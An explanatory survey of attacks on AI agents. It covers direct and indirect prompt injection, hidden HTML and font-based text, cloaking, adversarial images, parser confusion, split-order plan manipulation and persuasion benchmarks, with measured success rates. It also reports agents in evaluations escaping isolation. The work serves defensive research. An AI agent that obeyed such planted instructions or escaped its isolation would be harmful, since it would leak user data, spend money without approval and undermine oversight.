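# Attacks on AI agents that manipulate perception, goals, memory and actions

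## What an AI agent is, and how it can be steered without a break-in

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a task over several steps, reading content, retaining information and calling tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent may search the web, open a file, run a program or send a message, then use the result to choose what to do next. Some agents work in their user's mailbox and documents, others in a programmer's source code or a web browser.

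The model chooses each step based on the text it is given, and much of that text comes from people other than the user. Those people can try to influence the choice without a password or a software bug, simply by writing a web page or an email that the agent reads. These attacks can target what the agent perceives, its goal, its memory or the tools it uses.

### The agent's loop

*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop of four steps: plan, select a tool, execute, and update the state. The loop repeats until the agent meets the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

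Take an assistant with access to its user's email, calendar and the web. The user asks it to find a free evening next week for dinner with a colleague, Priya, and to suggest a restaurant. The assistant searches the mailbox for Priya's last message, checks the calendar, finds a stored note that the user is vegetarian, opens some restaurant reviews and drafts a reply. At every step the software around the model assembles a *context*: all the text and other input the model receives when it chooses its next step. In simple notation, the context at step *t* is

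*C*ₜ = (*S*, *U*, *M*ₜ, *H*ₜ, *O*ₜ)

where *S* stands for the system instructions, *U* for the user's task, *M*ₜ for retrieved memory, *H*ₜ for the history of the task so far and *O*ₜ for the newest observation. The model then draws its next action *a*ₜ from a probability distribution that depends on the whole context:

*a*ₜ ~ *p*(*a* | *C*ₜ)

An agent's action may be a tool call, such as a calendar search, or the final answer. When a tool runs, its output becomes the next observation, and the previous observation and action are added to the history. Outsiders can influence most of these elements.

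| Term | In the dinner task | Who normally writes it | An outsider's way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*, system instructions | The developer's rules, plus descriptions of the mail, calendar and web tools | The developer and the makers of the tools | Supplying a tool whose description the agent loads |
| *U*, user's task | The request about Priya | The user | Tricking the user into pasting prepared text |
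| *M*ₜ, retrieved memory | The note about vegetarian food, and any stored documents | The agent and the user | Getting the agent to save planted content, or adding a document to the store |
| *H*ₜ, history | Messages and pages from earlier steps | The agent's software | Anything planted in an earlier observation |
| *O*ₜ, new observation | The review page now open | Anyone | Publishing a page, or sending an email or an invitation |

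Text can move from one part of the context to another. A review page is an observation at one step and part of the history at the next. If the assistant saves a note about the page, the same words can return as memory in a different task a month later. The developer's instructions are the hardest part of the context for an outsider to reach, and changing them normally takes an insider or a real break-in.

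An attacker who controls *O*ₜ can only shift the odds that the model will choose a particular action *a*ₜ, so the same planted text may work on one run and fail on the next.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore those directions and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. A longer prompt with a warning about such tricks did not prevent this. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name *prompt injection* for placing instructions in a model's context so that it follows them against the wishes of its user or developer.

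Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by inserting a visitor's input into a string, so a visitor who types a fragment of command language can get it executed. Programmers solved this problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models. Four days after his first post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. In April 2023 he added to the first post that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

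A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers use role tags to label each part of the sequence, such as system instructions, user requests and tool output. They train models to give system instructions more authority than user requests, and user requests more than tool output. But the tags are also tokens in the same sequence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary.

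In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how models represent role tags internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same for every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag itself. They then wrapped real user messages in the tag for tool output. The style of the text outweighed its tag in the four models they examined, with the probe assigning a probability of 76 to 88% that the text was the user's and never more than 20% that it was tool output.

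The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues put a command to upload a file of secrets into web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the wording around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most strongly. In another experiment, they added text forged to resemble the model's own private reasoning. This raised the success rate of injected commands to between 56 and 70% on every model, from 26% on one model and 0 to 2% on the rest.

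The probes suggest that models obey commands in a web page because they fail to register where the text came from, rather than recognising it as a web page and obeying anyway. If so, models resist the plain commands largely because they are familiar with known attacks, and new wording would defeat that resistance. However, the probes cover only four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the attacks went no further than the GPT-5 family, so larger or later models may differ.

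Researchers disagree about whether this can be fixed inside the model. Ye and colleagues treat a clean internal separation of roles as an open research problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, is more pessimistic. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data, and proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats a program. The conjecture is unproven, but the evidence so far leans towards it. Ye and colleagues cite human testers who routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

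Perfectly separating instructions from data would also leave a problem that databases do not have, because an agent often has to act on instructions it finds in the data it reads. Priya's email may say "book somewhere near the station and send me the address", and the user would want the assistant to comply. Tool descriptions and skill files (packaged instructions for a kind of task) consist of instructions by design. The agent has to decide whose instructions carry authority, and for what. The text itself is poor evidence for that, since an attacker can write anything in it.

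### Direct and indirect injection

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the person talking to the model. Willison recorded an early case from September 2022, involving a recruitment firm's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People sent the bot posts containing instructions, and harmed the firm by getting the bot to reveal its original prompt and produce a threat against the president.

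*Indirect* prompt injection reaches an agent through content it fetches, such as a web page or email, and the victim is the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. They pointed out that once an application retrieves outside text, a stranger can prompt the model without opening the application. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications built on GPT-4. In one case, hidden text on a web page changed the behaviour of the Bing Chat sidebar open beside it.

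Greshake and colleagues classified injections by how the text reaches the model. An attacker can plant the text on a web page or in a code library for a search to retrieve, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. A short injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The possible harms they listed include data theft, fraud, false summaries and self-spreading messages. Their qualitative demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would work.

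One of their delivery routes doesn't fit neatly into either type. A user copies text from an attacker's website, unaware that it contains a prompt, and pastes it into a chatbot. The text enters through *U*, the channel for the user's own words, as in direct injection, but the user is the victim.

Prompt injection also overlaps with the *jailbreak*, input that makes a model do what its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. But their aims differ, and an injected instruction can request something ordinary, such as forwarding an email, that no assistant should refuse when its user asks. A model that resisted every jailbreak could therefore still follow an instruction on a restaurant page to forward the user's invoices.

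### Break-ins, and agents that misbehave unprompted

In a break-in, an intruder defeats a security control, for example by logging in with a stolen password or exploiting a memory-corruption bug, a programming error that lets an attacker overwrite a computer's working memory (not an agent's stored notes). When injected text makes the dinner assistant forward invoices, no control fails in that sense. The mail server receives a valid request, with valid credentials, from software that the user authorised. Security engineers call such an assistant a *confused deputy*, meaning a program with legitimate authority that another party tricks into misusing it. The attacker in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* needs only to influence some web page, document, code repository or tool output that the agent will encounter. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals or an earlier compromise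 of the operating system or sandbox.

An attacker can combine manipulation with a conventional break-in. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 flaws in 11 agent frameworks through which an attacker could run code on the host machine. These are conventional bugs that a programmer can patch, but injected text may lead the model to write the input that triggers them. After the patch, an attacker can still manipulate the agent but has less to gain from doing so.

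Agents can also do harm with no attacker involved. An assistant may misread a request and send a file to the wrong Priya. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a far more serious case, in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A log of actions may not be enough to tell such behaviour from an injection, since both can end in a leak of private data. The cause hardly matters when enforcing a rule against such leaks, and the position paper recommends controls that block forbidden actions whatever produced them. But explaining or counting attacks does require knowing whether outside content steered the agent.

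### Two maps of the attacks

Researchers have grouped these attacks in several ways, and two of the schemes together cover most of the attacks. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, SSRN, 2026) defines an *agent trap* as content in the environment built to misdirect or exploit an agent that reads it, and sorts traps by the part of the agent's operation they attack.

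| Class of trap | Target | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands in material that the agent parses and a person does not see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted wording or framing, without an overt command |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False or dormant entries in document stores, saved memories or worked examples |
| Behavioural control | Action | Explicit commands to drop safeguards, send out data or start sub-agents |
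| Systemic | Many agents together | Signals that set off harmful collective behaviour |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Agent output that wears down or misleads the person who approves it |

Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that the classes overlap. For example, a hidden instruction on a restaurant page for the assistant to forward invoices is both content injection, because it is hidden in the page, and behavioural control, because it is a command to act.

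There is also much more evidence for some classes than for others. Franklin and colleagues describe the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical, but according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* (2026), Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper's citations support its more cautious description. For payloads split among several agents, Franklin and colleagues cite experiments with backdoors in language models and infer that the method could carry over. For attacks on the human overseer, they cite little beyond one incident report, about summarising tools that repeated ransomware commands as if they were repair instructions.

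For *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) screened 186 published sources up to July 2026, including papers, security advisories and incident reports, and kept 98. To qualify, a source had to describe a concrete attack path, a security effect or a safeguard in enough technical detail. They excluded ordinary model errors, hallucinations and bias, along with attacks whose only result was an undesirable text response. They then extracted 284 "atomic" attacks. Two descriptions count as separate attacks if the causal mechanism or attack surface materially differs, or if a difference in access, delivery, entry point, trigger or essential target changes the process. A change of wording, victim model or objective is not enough. They assigned each attack to exactly one class, according to its decisive cause.

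| Class in *Agents of Chaos* | Attacks | Share of attacks | Sources covering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | 70 | 24.6% | 21 |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 20.1% | 38 |
| Agent skills and supply chain | 51 | 18.0% | 17 |
| Memory and RAG poisoning | 34 | 12.0% | 21 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | 8.5% | 10 |
| Backdoors and trigger-conditioned compromise | 19 | 6.7% | 14 |
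| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | 6.3% | 12 |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | 11 | 3.9% | 4 |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that agents use to discover and call outside tools. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a document store and adding the best matches to the model's context. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears.

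Truong-Le and colleagues recorded where each attack enters and what triggers it. In 28 attacks, the payload (the part of the attacker's content meant to change what the agent does) is in external content and takes effect as soon as the agent processes it. In 33, it is in a tool's description and takes effect when the agent selects or calls the tool. Ten enter when the agent writes to its memory and take effect when it recalls the entry. A scan of one page at one moment would miss many of the delayed attacks.

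Two coders identified and classified attacks independently before a third step settled their differences. On the 159 records that both had identified and classified, they chose the same class 78.6% of the time, a kappa of 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, so 0.75 is respectable. However, it excludes the records that only one coder found, which were the majority. The coders shared only 164 of 367 distinct attack identifiers. The total of 284 is therefore less reliable than the classes, because the coders agreed much less on what counted as one attack than on what kind of attack it was.

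The splitting rule also affects the ranking. Tool attacks rank first with 70 from 21 sources, more than three per source, while prompt injection has 57 from 38. Under the rule, the same injection delivered by web page, email or document can count as one attack, which keeps the prompt-injection total down. Goal manipulation may rank last partly because none of the seven families of search queries specifically targeted goals or planning. Truong-Le and colleagues say the frequencies reflect the reviewed literature, not how common or severe the attacks are in practice.

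The two classifications differ in several ways. Manipulated tool descriptions belong to the largest class in *Agents of Chaos* but have no class of their own in Franklin and colleagues' scheme. Franklin and colleagues include the human overseer as a target, while the review has no class for it. They also count slanted wording that only tilts a summary as a trap, which the review excludes unless it leads to a security effect. The review also catalogues safeguards and arranges attacks in a six-stage lifecycle, and Franklin and colleagues' classification by target does neither.

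### Attack success rate

Most experiments in this field report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its stated aim:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

An attack's success rate depends on whether the stated aim is partial or complete. Suppose a researcher plants the invoice instruction on 100 restaurant pages. The assistant starts looking for invoices in 60 runs and sends them to the attacker in 15. The partial rate of 60% measures how often the model took up the injected instruction, while the complete rate of 15% measures how often the user lost data.

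Franklin and colleagues report that on WASP, a benchmark of injections against web agents, simple human-written injections partly took over the agent in up to 86% of scenarios but achieved the attacker's full goal substantially less often. Both rates matter, because the first alone would lead a reader to overestimate the harm, and the second alone might suggest that the agents had resisted. Such a gap can come from a safeguard that stops the last step, or from an agent that isn't capable enough to finish a long task. An agent's lack of skill is poor protection, because a more capable agent may finish.

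Similar attack rates from different experiments can measure very different outcomes. Franklin and colleagues cite one study in which adversarial text in page elements altered 15 to 29% of an agent's summaries, depending on the model, and another in which injected messages got agents to email out personal data, such as account details and addresses, about 20% of the time on average. In their agent experiments, Ye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server.

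An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker who tries a hundred times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent. A payload that fails on a given model may keep failing, while an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

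## Attacks on what the agent perceives

Before the dinner assistant's model processes a restaurant's page, the software around the model converts the page into a form it can use. The result can include text that no person sees and leave out things that a person would notice. An attacker who controls part of the page can use these differences to influence the agent without alerting the user.

### From the server to the context

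A web server answers a request with headers, which are short technical fields, and an HTML body containing the page's text, tags, comments, scripts and metadata. The browser then renders the page by applying style rules, running scripts, loading fonts and images, and drawing the result on the screen. People see only the finished page, but an agent's software can copy the page at any of these stages and may combine several copies.

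| Copy that the agent receives | What it can contain that a person does not see | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw response or HTML | Headers, comments, metadata and all hidden text | The page's appearance |
| Extracted text | Text that style rules make transparent or tiny | The tags and styling that would reveal the hiding |
| Accessibility tree | Labels and descriptions intended for screen readers | Colours, layout and the content of images |
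| Screenshot | Very faint text and small changes to pixels | Addresses behind links and buttons |

The accessibility tree is a structured outline of a web page. Browsers build it for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users.

Finally, the software places its copy in the model's context, beside the user's task. It may shorten a long page, shrink a screenshot or add markers for where the page begins and ends, and attackers can exploit these steps too. *LoginTrap* (2026), a study of phishing-style attacks on web agents, also lists a site's interaction flow (the series of pages and clicks it leads visitors through) as an attack route.

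### Text hidden by markup, styling or fonts

HTML has many places for text that a browser never displays, and style rules can make displayed text unreadable. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, tested eight ways of hiding an instruction. They built 141 pairs of pages that differed only in the hidden instruction, then gave two models the full HTML and visible text of every page to summarise. They checked the summaries by hand and found that the instruction had changed 41 of 140 (29%) by Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 22 of 140 (16%) by Google's Gemma 9B. Franklin and colleagues' range of 15 to 29% comes from this study.

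All the successes came from four of the eight methods: metadata, comments, transparent text and, in two cases, a script element. Instructions in image descriptions, screen-reader labels, encoded attributes and blocks the page doesn't display never worked. In one success, the model summarized customer reviews in pirate speech, which shows that it followed the instruction, but such a summary would be unlikely to deceive a user.

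Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found lower rates in a much larger study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for known injection phrases, added results from two databases of internet-connected servers, and checked the matches. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the crawl alone, about eight pages in a million were affected. People could not see 87% of the injections, and about half were in the headers. Many came from site owners who wanted to protect their content or detect bots, and more than half of the injections simply tried to garble the output of any system that read them.

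Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 distinct injections of this kind by having 13 models summarise the affected pages in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total. The models followed the injected instructions in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML and on structured snapshots of the rendered page, and 0.2% on raw responses. Converting a page to plain text removes the tags and styling that show an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like any other sentence. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge the source of text largely by its style.

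The rates on HTML and raw responses are low partly because 20% and 26% of those runs, respectively, ended in errors. Most of these errors occurred because the page was too long for the model. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

These rates supersede Verma and Yadav's for hidden web text in summaries, because they come from more models and from injections found on real sites. They do not show that models have improved, because many of the real injections were crude. They also do not measure what an agent with tools would do next.

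An attacker can also hide text that does not read as an instruction at all. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, targeted an agent that reads the accessibility tree and runs on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They used an automated search that repeatedly swaps tokens in a string to make a chosen action more likely, such as a click on an advertisement. The search looks for the string *z* that minimises

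−Σᵢ log *p*(*y* | *a*ᵢ, *z*, *b*ᵢ)

where *y* is the action the attacker wants, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the text before and after the string in the *i*-th training prompt. The sum runs over 25 different user requests, so that the string will work whatever the user asks for. On 200 test requests for each of five real websites, the strings triggered the chosen action at least 83% of the time.

Stealing passwords was harder. A string that Johnson and colleagues trained on eight login pages extracted a username or password on 6 of 11 new pages, and both on only 3. The strings also failed on two other models. The search requires access to the target model's internal values, so it threatens agents built on open models more directly. However, training one string against several models might make it transfer to others.

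Attackers can also hide text using fonts. A computer stores each character as a numeric code, and a font file determines which shape, or glyph, appears for that code. If an attacker supplies a font that draws the wrong glyphs, a person sees a harmless sentence while software that extracts the text gets a different one. An agent that worked only from screenshots would see the same sentence as the person.

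Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, used such fonts in PDFs and web pages to make models repeat a planted message. The models repeated corporate slogans in 70% of attempts with PDFs and 47% with HTML, and political messages in 63% and 20%, respectively. The success rate rose from 10% with a single hidden prompt to as much as 50% with repeated ones.

In a second experiment, Xiong and colleagues connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to an email tool and hid a request to send the attacker personal data contained in the user's chat. A direct request obtained names in 50% of tests but never social security or credit card numbers. With a harmless-sounding pretext, the request obtained social security numbers in 20% of tests and credit card numbers in 30%. Xiong and colleagues attribute the increase to the wording, but in their regression only the sensitivity of the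 data had a statistically significant effect. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are likely to become outdated sooner than the mechanism.

### Cloaking

A site can also send the agent a different page from the one it sends human visitors. This practice, called *cloaking*, is older than AI agents. Fraudulent sites use it to show a harmless page to security scanners and a harmful one to their victims.

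A server has to recognise agents before it can cloak a page against them. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes several clues: automation software leaves traces in the browser, cloud-based agents connect from data centres, and some agents fill in forms instantly or move the mouse unnaturally. Some companies also publish identifying details of their agents. *FP-Agent* (2026) examines the browser characteristics and behaviour of seven browsing agents to give website operators finer control over them, but an attacker could use the same signals.

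Zychlinski built a site that showed people ordinary software documentation. When the server recognised an agent, it instead returned a page that required authentication with a secret key stored on the user's computer. He tested the coding tool Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three models disclosed the key. The paper describes one site and doesn't report the number of trials, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often.

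A suspicious user who opens the same address as the agent will find nothing wrong if the page is cloaked. Cloaking also makes injections harder to count, so the number of cloaked injections on the web is unknown. Khodayari and colleagues' crawl would miss any page that a site shows only to particular agents. When they revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone, and they could not always tell whether a page had changed or the site was treating automated browsers differently.

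### Instructions in images and audio

Many agents now work from screenshots, so an attacker can put an instruction in a picture, where a text filter will not find it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites two demonstrations from 2025. In one, the browser company Brave placed faint text in screenshots that the AI browser Comet processed. In the other, the security firm Trail of Bits made images containing instructions that became visible only after software shrank the images. Shrinking computes each new pixel from a few of the old ones, so a pattern that looks like texture at full size can form letters in the smaller image.

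Other image attacks make small changes to many pixels and contain no words. Johnson and colleagues trace the idea to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that imperceptible changes to an image could reliably alter a classifier's prediction.

To see why this works, let *x* be the image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, *C* the rest of the context and *y* the output the attacker wants. The attacker tries to reduce the loss

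*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *C*)

which falls as the wanted output becomes more likely. Let *g*ⱼ be the slope of the loss with respect to the *j*-th pixel value, meaning how fast the loss changes as that value changes. For a small change *δ* to the image,

*L*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *L*(*x*) + Σⱼ *g*ⱼ*δ*ⱼ

If no value may change by more than *ε*, the attacker does best by moving each one by *ε* in the direction that lowers the loss. This reduces the loss by about *ε* Σⱼ |*g*ⱼ|, which can be large even when every slope *g*ⱼ is tiny, because the sum has many terms.

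A screenshot of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million colour values. Suppose an attacker changes each by 0.004, roughly one step on a 256-level brightness scale, and the average slope is 0.0005. The loss falls by about 6, which makes the output the attacker wants about 400 times more likely. A one-in-a-million chance would rise to about one in 2,500. The approximation holds only for small steps, so in practice an attacker recalculates the slopes and repeats this many times.

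Calculating the slopes requires access to the model's internals, so attackers need an open model or a substitute similar enough to the target for the changes to transfer. Browsers and agents also resize and compress images, which can destroy a delicate pattern. Zhang and colleagues mention a method called WebInject, which addresses this by including an approximation of the rendering process in the optimisation. Attackers can also confine the changes to a region they control, such as an advertisement.

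Attackers could in principle use sound in similar ways. Transcription software turns an instruction spoken in a video into ordinary text, and a model that takes sound directly converts it into numbers that an attacker could adjust like pixels. Khodayari and colleagues searched only text, and Zhang and colleagues tested only web pages, so neither study measures how often audio could steer an agent.

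### Syntax that a filter and a model read differently

A browser follows strict rules about what each part of an HTML file means. For example, it treats everything between a comment's opening and closing marks as part of the comment. A language model has no parser to apply these rules and infers the structure from the text.

*Clouding the Mirror* (2026) describes *parser boundary confusion*, an attack that exploits the difference between how an HTML parser and a model process a page. The attacker puts text that resembles a closing tag, or a line announcing the end of the document, inside a comment or script. A filter that parses the HTML correctly treats this text as part of the comment or script and may ignore it. A model may instead treat it as the end of the untrusted page and read the words after it as new instructions, because the boundary, like a role tag, is text in the same sequence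 as everything else. The paper is about models that detect phishing sites, but the weakness could affect any agent that receives raw HTML.

Web addresses can cause a similar mismatch. A browser uses the part of an address after the # sign to find a place on the page and does not send it to the server. But an agent's software may include the full address in the context, where the model reads it as ordinary text. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used this to attack agents that keep no record of earlier pages. They put the instruction in a link's address, so it was still in the context after the agent clicked the link.

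Encoded text can also get past a filter that searches for suspicious phrases, because encoding turns those phrases into a string of letters and digits. The attack then works only if the model decodes the text and acts on it. In Verma and Yadav's tests, neither model followed an encoded instruction, so evading the filter may gain the attacker little.

### Instructions in plain sight

Attackers do not need these tricks, because an agent may also follow an instruction that anyone can read. The WASP benchmark tests this on working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site for software development. The attacker can post comments or report issues like any member, but cannot change the page's layout or add hidden elements. In these posts, the attacker claims that the agent must take an extra step to finish the user's task. The attacker's goals include deleting a project and changing the account's email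 address.

Depending on the model and setup, agents started to follow these posts in 17 to 86% of cases. They achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 17%. An agent built on OpenAI's o1 model had the highest rate on both measures. Most goals took several steps, and the hijacked agents often clicked the wrong thing or returned to the user's task, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence".

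That protection largely disappears when the attacker's goal takes only a few steps. Zhang and colleagues placed a pop-up on copies of ten real websites. Some pop-ups said the user's session had expired or asked visitors to prove they were human. The button led to the attacker's login or permission page, or started a download, but only the HTML showed this. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed anything into the login form or granted the permission.

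Without defences, the attack succeeded in 92% of runs against an agent that used only screenshots and 89% against one that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. After Zhang and colleagues adapted the pop-ups to each defence they tested, the average success rate was about 92% against both agents. These agents ran on an open model with only 8 billion parameters. The pages also worked on two other open models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, but the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

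WASP's figures come from GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites more recent figures for other models. In a browser test that allows the attacker several attempts at each scenario, the success rate was 49% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against its successor, Sonnet 4.6. The paper also cites a benchmark in which attacks worked 25% of the time on average across six leading models, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. The tests differ too much to combine their results, but they show that resistance varies widely between models and can change from one version to the next.

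Zychlinski recommends several defences, including deleting any text that a person could not see. This would remove most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, but also some text that agents need, such as the label of a button that shows only an icon. It would not remove the posts in WASP, the pop-ups or Zychlinski's request for a key, which were all in readable text. Hiding an instruction mainly keeps people from noticing it and does not make a model more likely to obey. Khodayari and colleagues' results suggest that a model obeys less often when it can tell that the text was hidden.

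Visible instructions are hard to filter because legitimate pages contain them too. After Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their malicious pop-ups, it stopped every attack, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for the screenshot-only agent and 77% for the other. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) finds a similar problem in a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether an injection is present. Even the most advanced of the 16 models tested raised many false alarms.

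## Attacks on the agent's goals and reasoning

*Goal hijacking* means replacing or altering the objective an agent is working towards, but people use the term for three different ways an attacker's text can change what the agent does once it is in the agent's context. The text may contain a command to do another task. It may mislead the agent about the facts, so that the agent pursues the right task but reaches the wrong conclusion. Or it may change the agent's plan, so that a series of reasonable-looking steps serves the attacker.

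### One purchase, attacked in three ways

Suppose an office manager asks a purchasing agent to buy ten desk chairs with good back support for at most £2,000. Company policy requires the manager's approval before the agent spends more than £500 with a new supplier. The agent searches several shops, reads reviews, writes a plan and places the order. A dishonest seller controls one of the product pages.

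*Task replacement.* The page contains an instruction to forget the chairs and buy gift cards for the seller. If the agent obeys, anyone who compares the purchase with the request will notice that they are unrelated.

*Misleading evidence.* The seller's page includes a false claim that an independent laboratory ranked its chair first for back support, and fake reviews support the claim. The agent compares the chairs by the manager's criteria and buys the seller's chair. The request, the plan and the receipt all match, but the agent relied on false information.

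*Plan manipulation.* The page says that the shop sells chairs in pairs and recommends a separate order for each pair. The agent writes five orders of £390 into its plan. The purchasing software compares each order with the £500 limit and approves it, so £1,950 goes to a supplier that the manager never approved. In symbols, with *x*ᵢ for the *i*-th order and *L* for the limit,

*x*ᵢ ≤ *L* for every *i*, but Σᵢ *x*ᵢ > *L*

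The manager's request, *U*, stays in the context throughout. In task replacement, the agent treats part of an observation, *O*ₜ, as if it were *U*. With misleading evidence, the agent treats *O*ₜ as information, but the information is false or slanted. Plan manipulation changes the history, *H*ₜ, where many agents record their plan and progress.

A filter that searches for instructions may catch the command about gift cards, but it would miss the fake ranking, which contains none. A checker would need to know something about the chairs to reject that ranking. The split order passes every check that looks at a single step, because only the total breaks the rule.

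Real attacks often mix these methods, as the WASP posts did by presenting a command as part of the user's task.

### Persuading an agent to leave its task

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether techniques for persuading people can also divert agents. The 25% average across six leading models mentioned earlier comes from this benchmark. TRAP uses working copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, the food-delivery site DoorDash and the freelance marketplace Upwork, with three ordinary tasks on each. The attacker's text appears where a member of the public could write it, such as the location field of a calendar event.

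Each text urges the agent to click a button or link, using one of Robert Cialdini's seven principles of influence and one of five methods for manipulating language models. The principles are authority, reciprocity, scarcity, liking, social proof (other people have already done it), consistency (it follows from an earlier commitment) and unity (a shared identity). The 18 tasks, seven principles and five methods give 630 combinations, which Korgul and colleagues ran once on each model.

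| Model | Agent clicked through to the attacker's site | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 67% |

An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked, so the results measure redirection but not what the agent would do on the attacker's site. Korgul and colleagues suggest that robust models are also better at staying on task, and GPT-5 and Claude fit that pattern. Llama 4 Maverick is an exception because it resisted more attacks than most models but could rarely complete the ordinary tasks. It may have avoided some attacks through lack of skill.

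Korgul and colleagues report each technique's share of the 948 successful attacks. Each persuasion principle was used in 540 runs and each method in 756, so these shares can be converted to success rates. Social proof worked in 32% of runs, consistency in 31%, authority in 24% and unity in 18%. Among the methods, an appended adversarial string worked in 31% of runs and a ready-made list of reasoning steps in 30%. Telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions worked in only 15%, which fits earlier evidence that models resist familiar commands.

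Some persuasion principles accompanied more successes than others, but these rates do not show how much persuasion adds to an attack's success, because TRAP has no texts without it. The most successful principle also varied by model. It was authority for DeepSeek-R1 and reciprocity for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

How the text was presented made a larger difference. On one email task, Korgul and colleagues gave three models the same 35 texts with either a button or a link. Attacks with buttons succeeded 46 to 66% of the time, and those with links 6 to 9%. In a task on the LinkedIn copy, the user asked where a candidate was allowed to work. Attacks on three open models succeeded 52% of the time when placed in the candidate's "About" section, where the answer would normally be, and 4% when placed in an unrelated post.

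Attacks also succeeded more often when the text matched the user's task. In one calendar task, Korgul and colleagues changed phrases such as "access the content" to "access the meeting details", and the average success rate rose from 3% to 19%. In a food-delivery task, similar changes raised it from 7% to 17%. They caution that the experiment was small, and DeepSeek-R1 became slightly less vulnerable in the food-delivery task. But attackers could easily make such changes, because many users give their agents nearly identical tasks.

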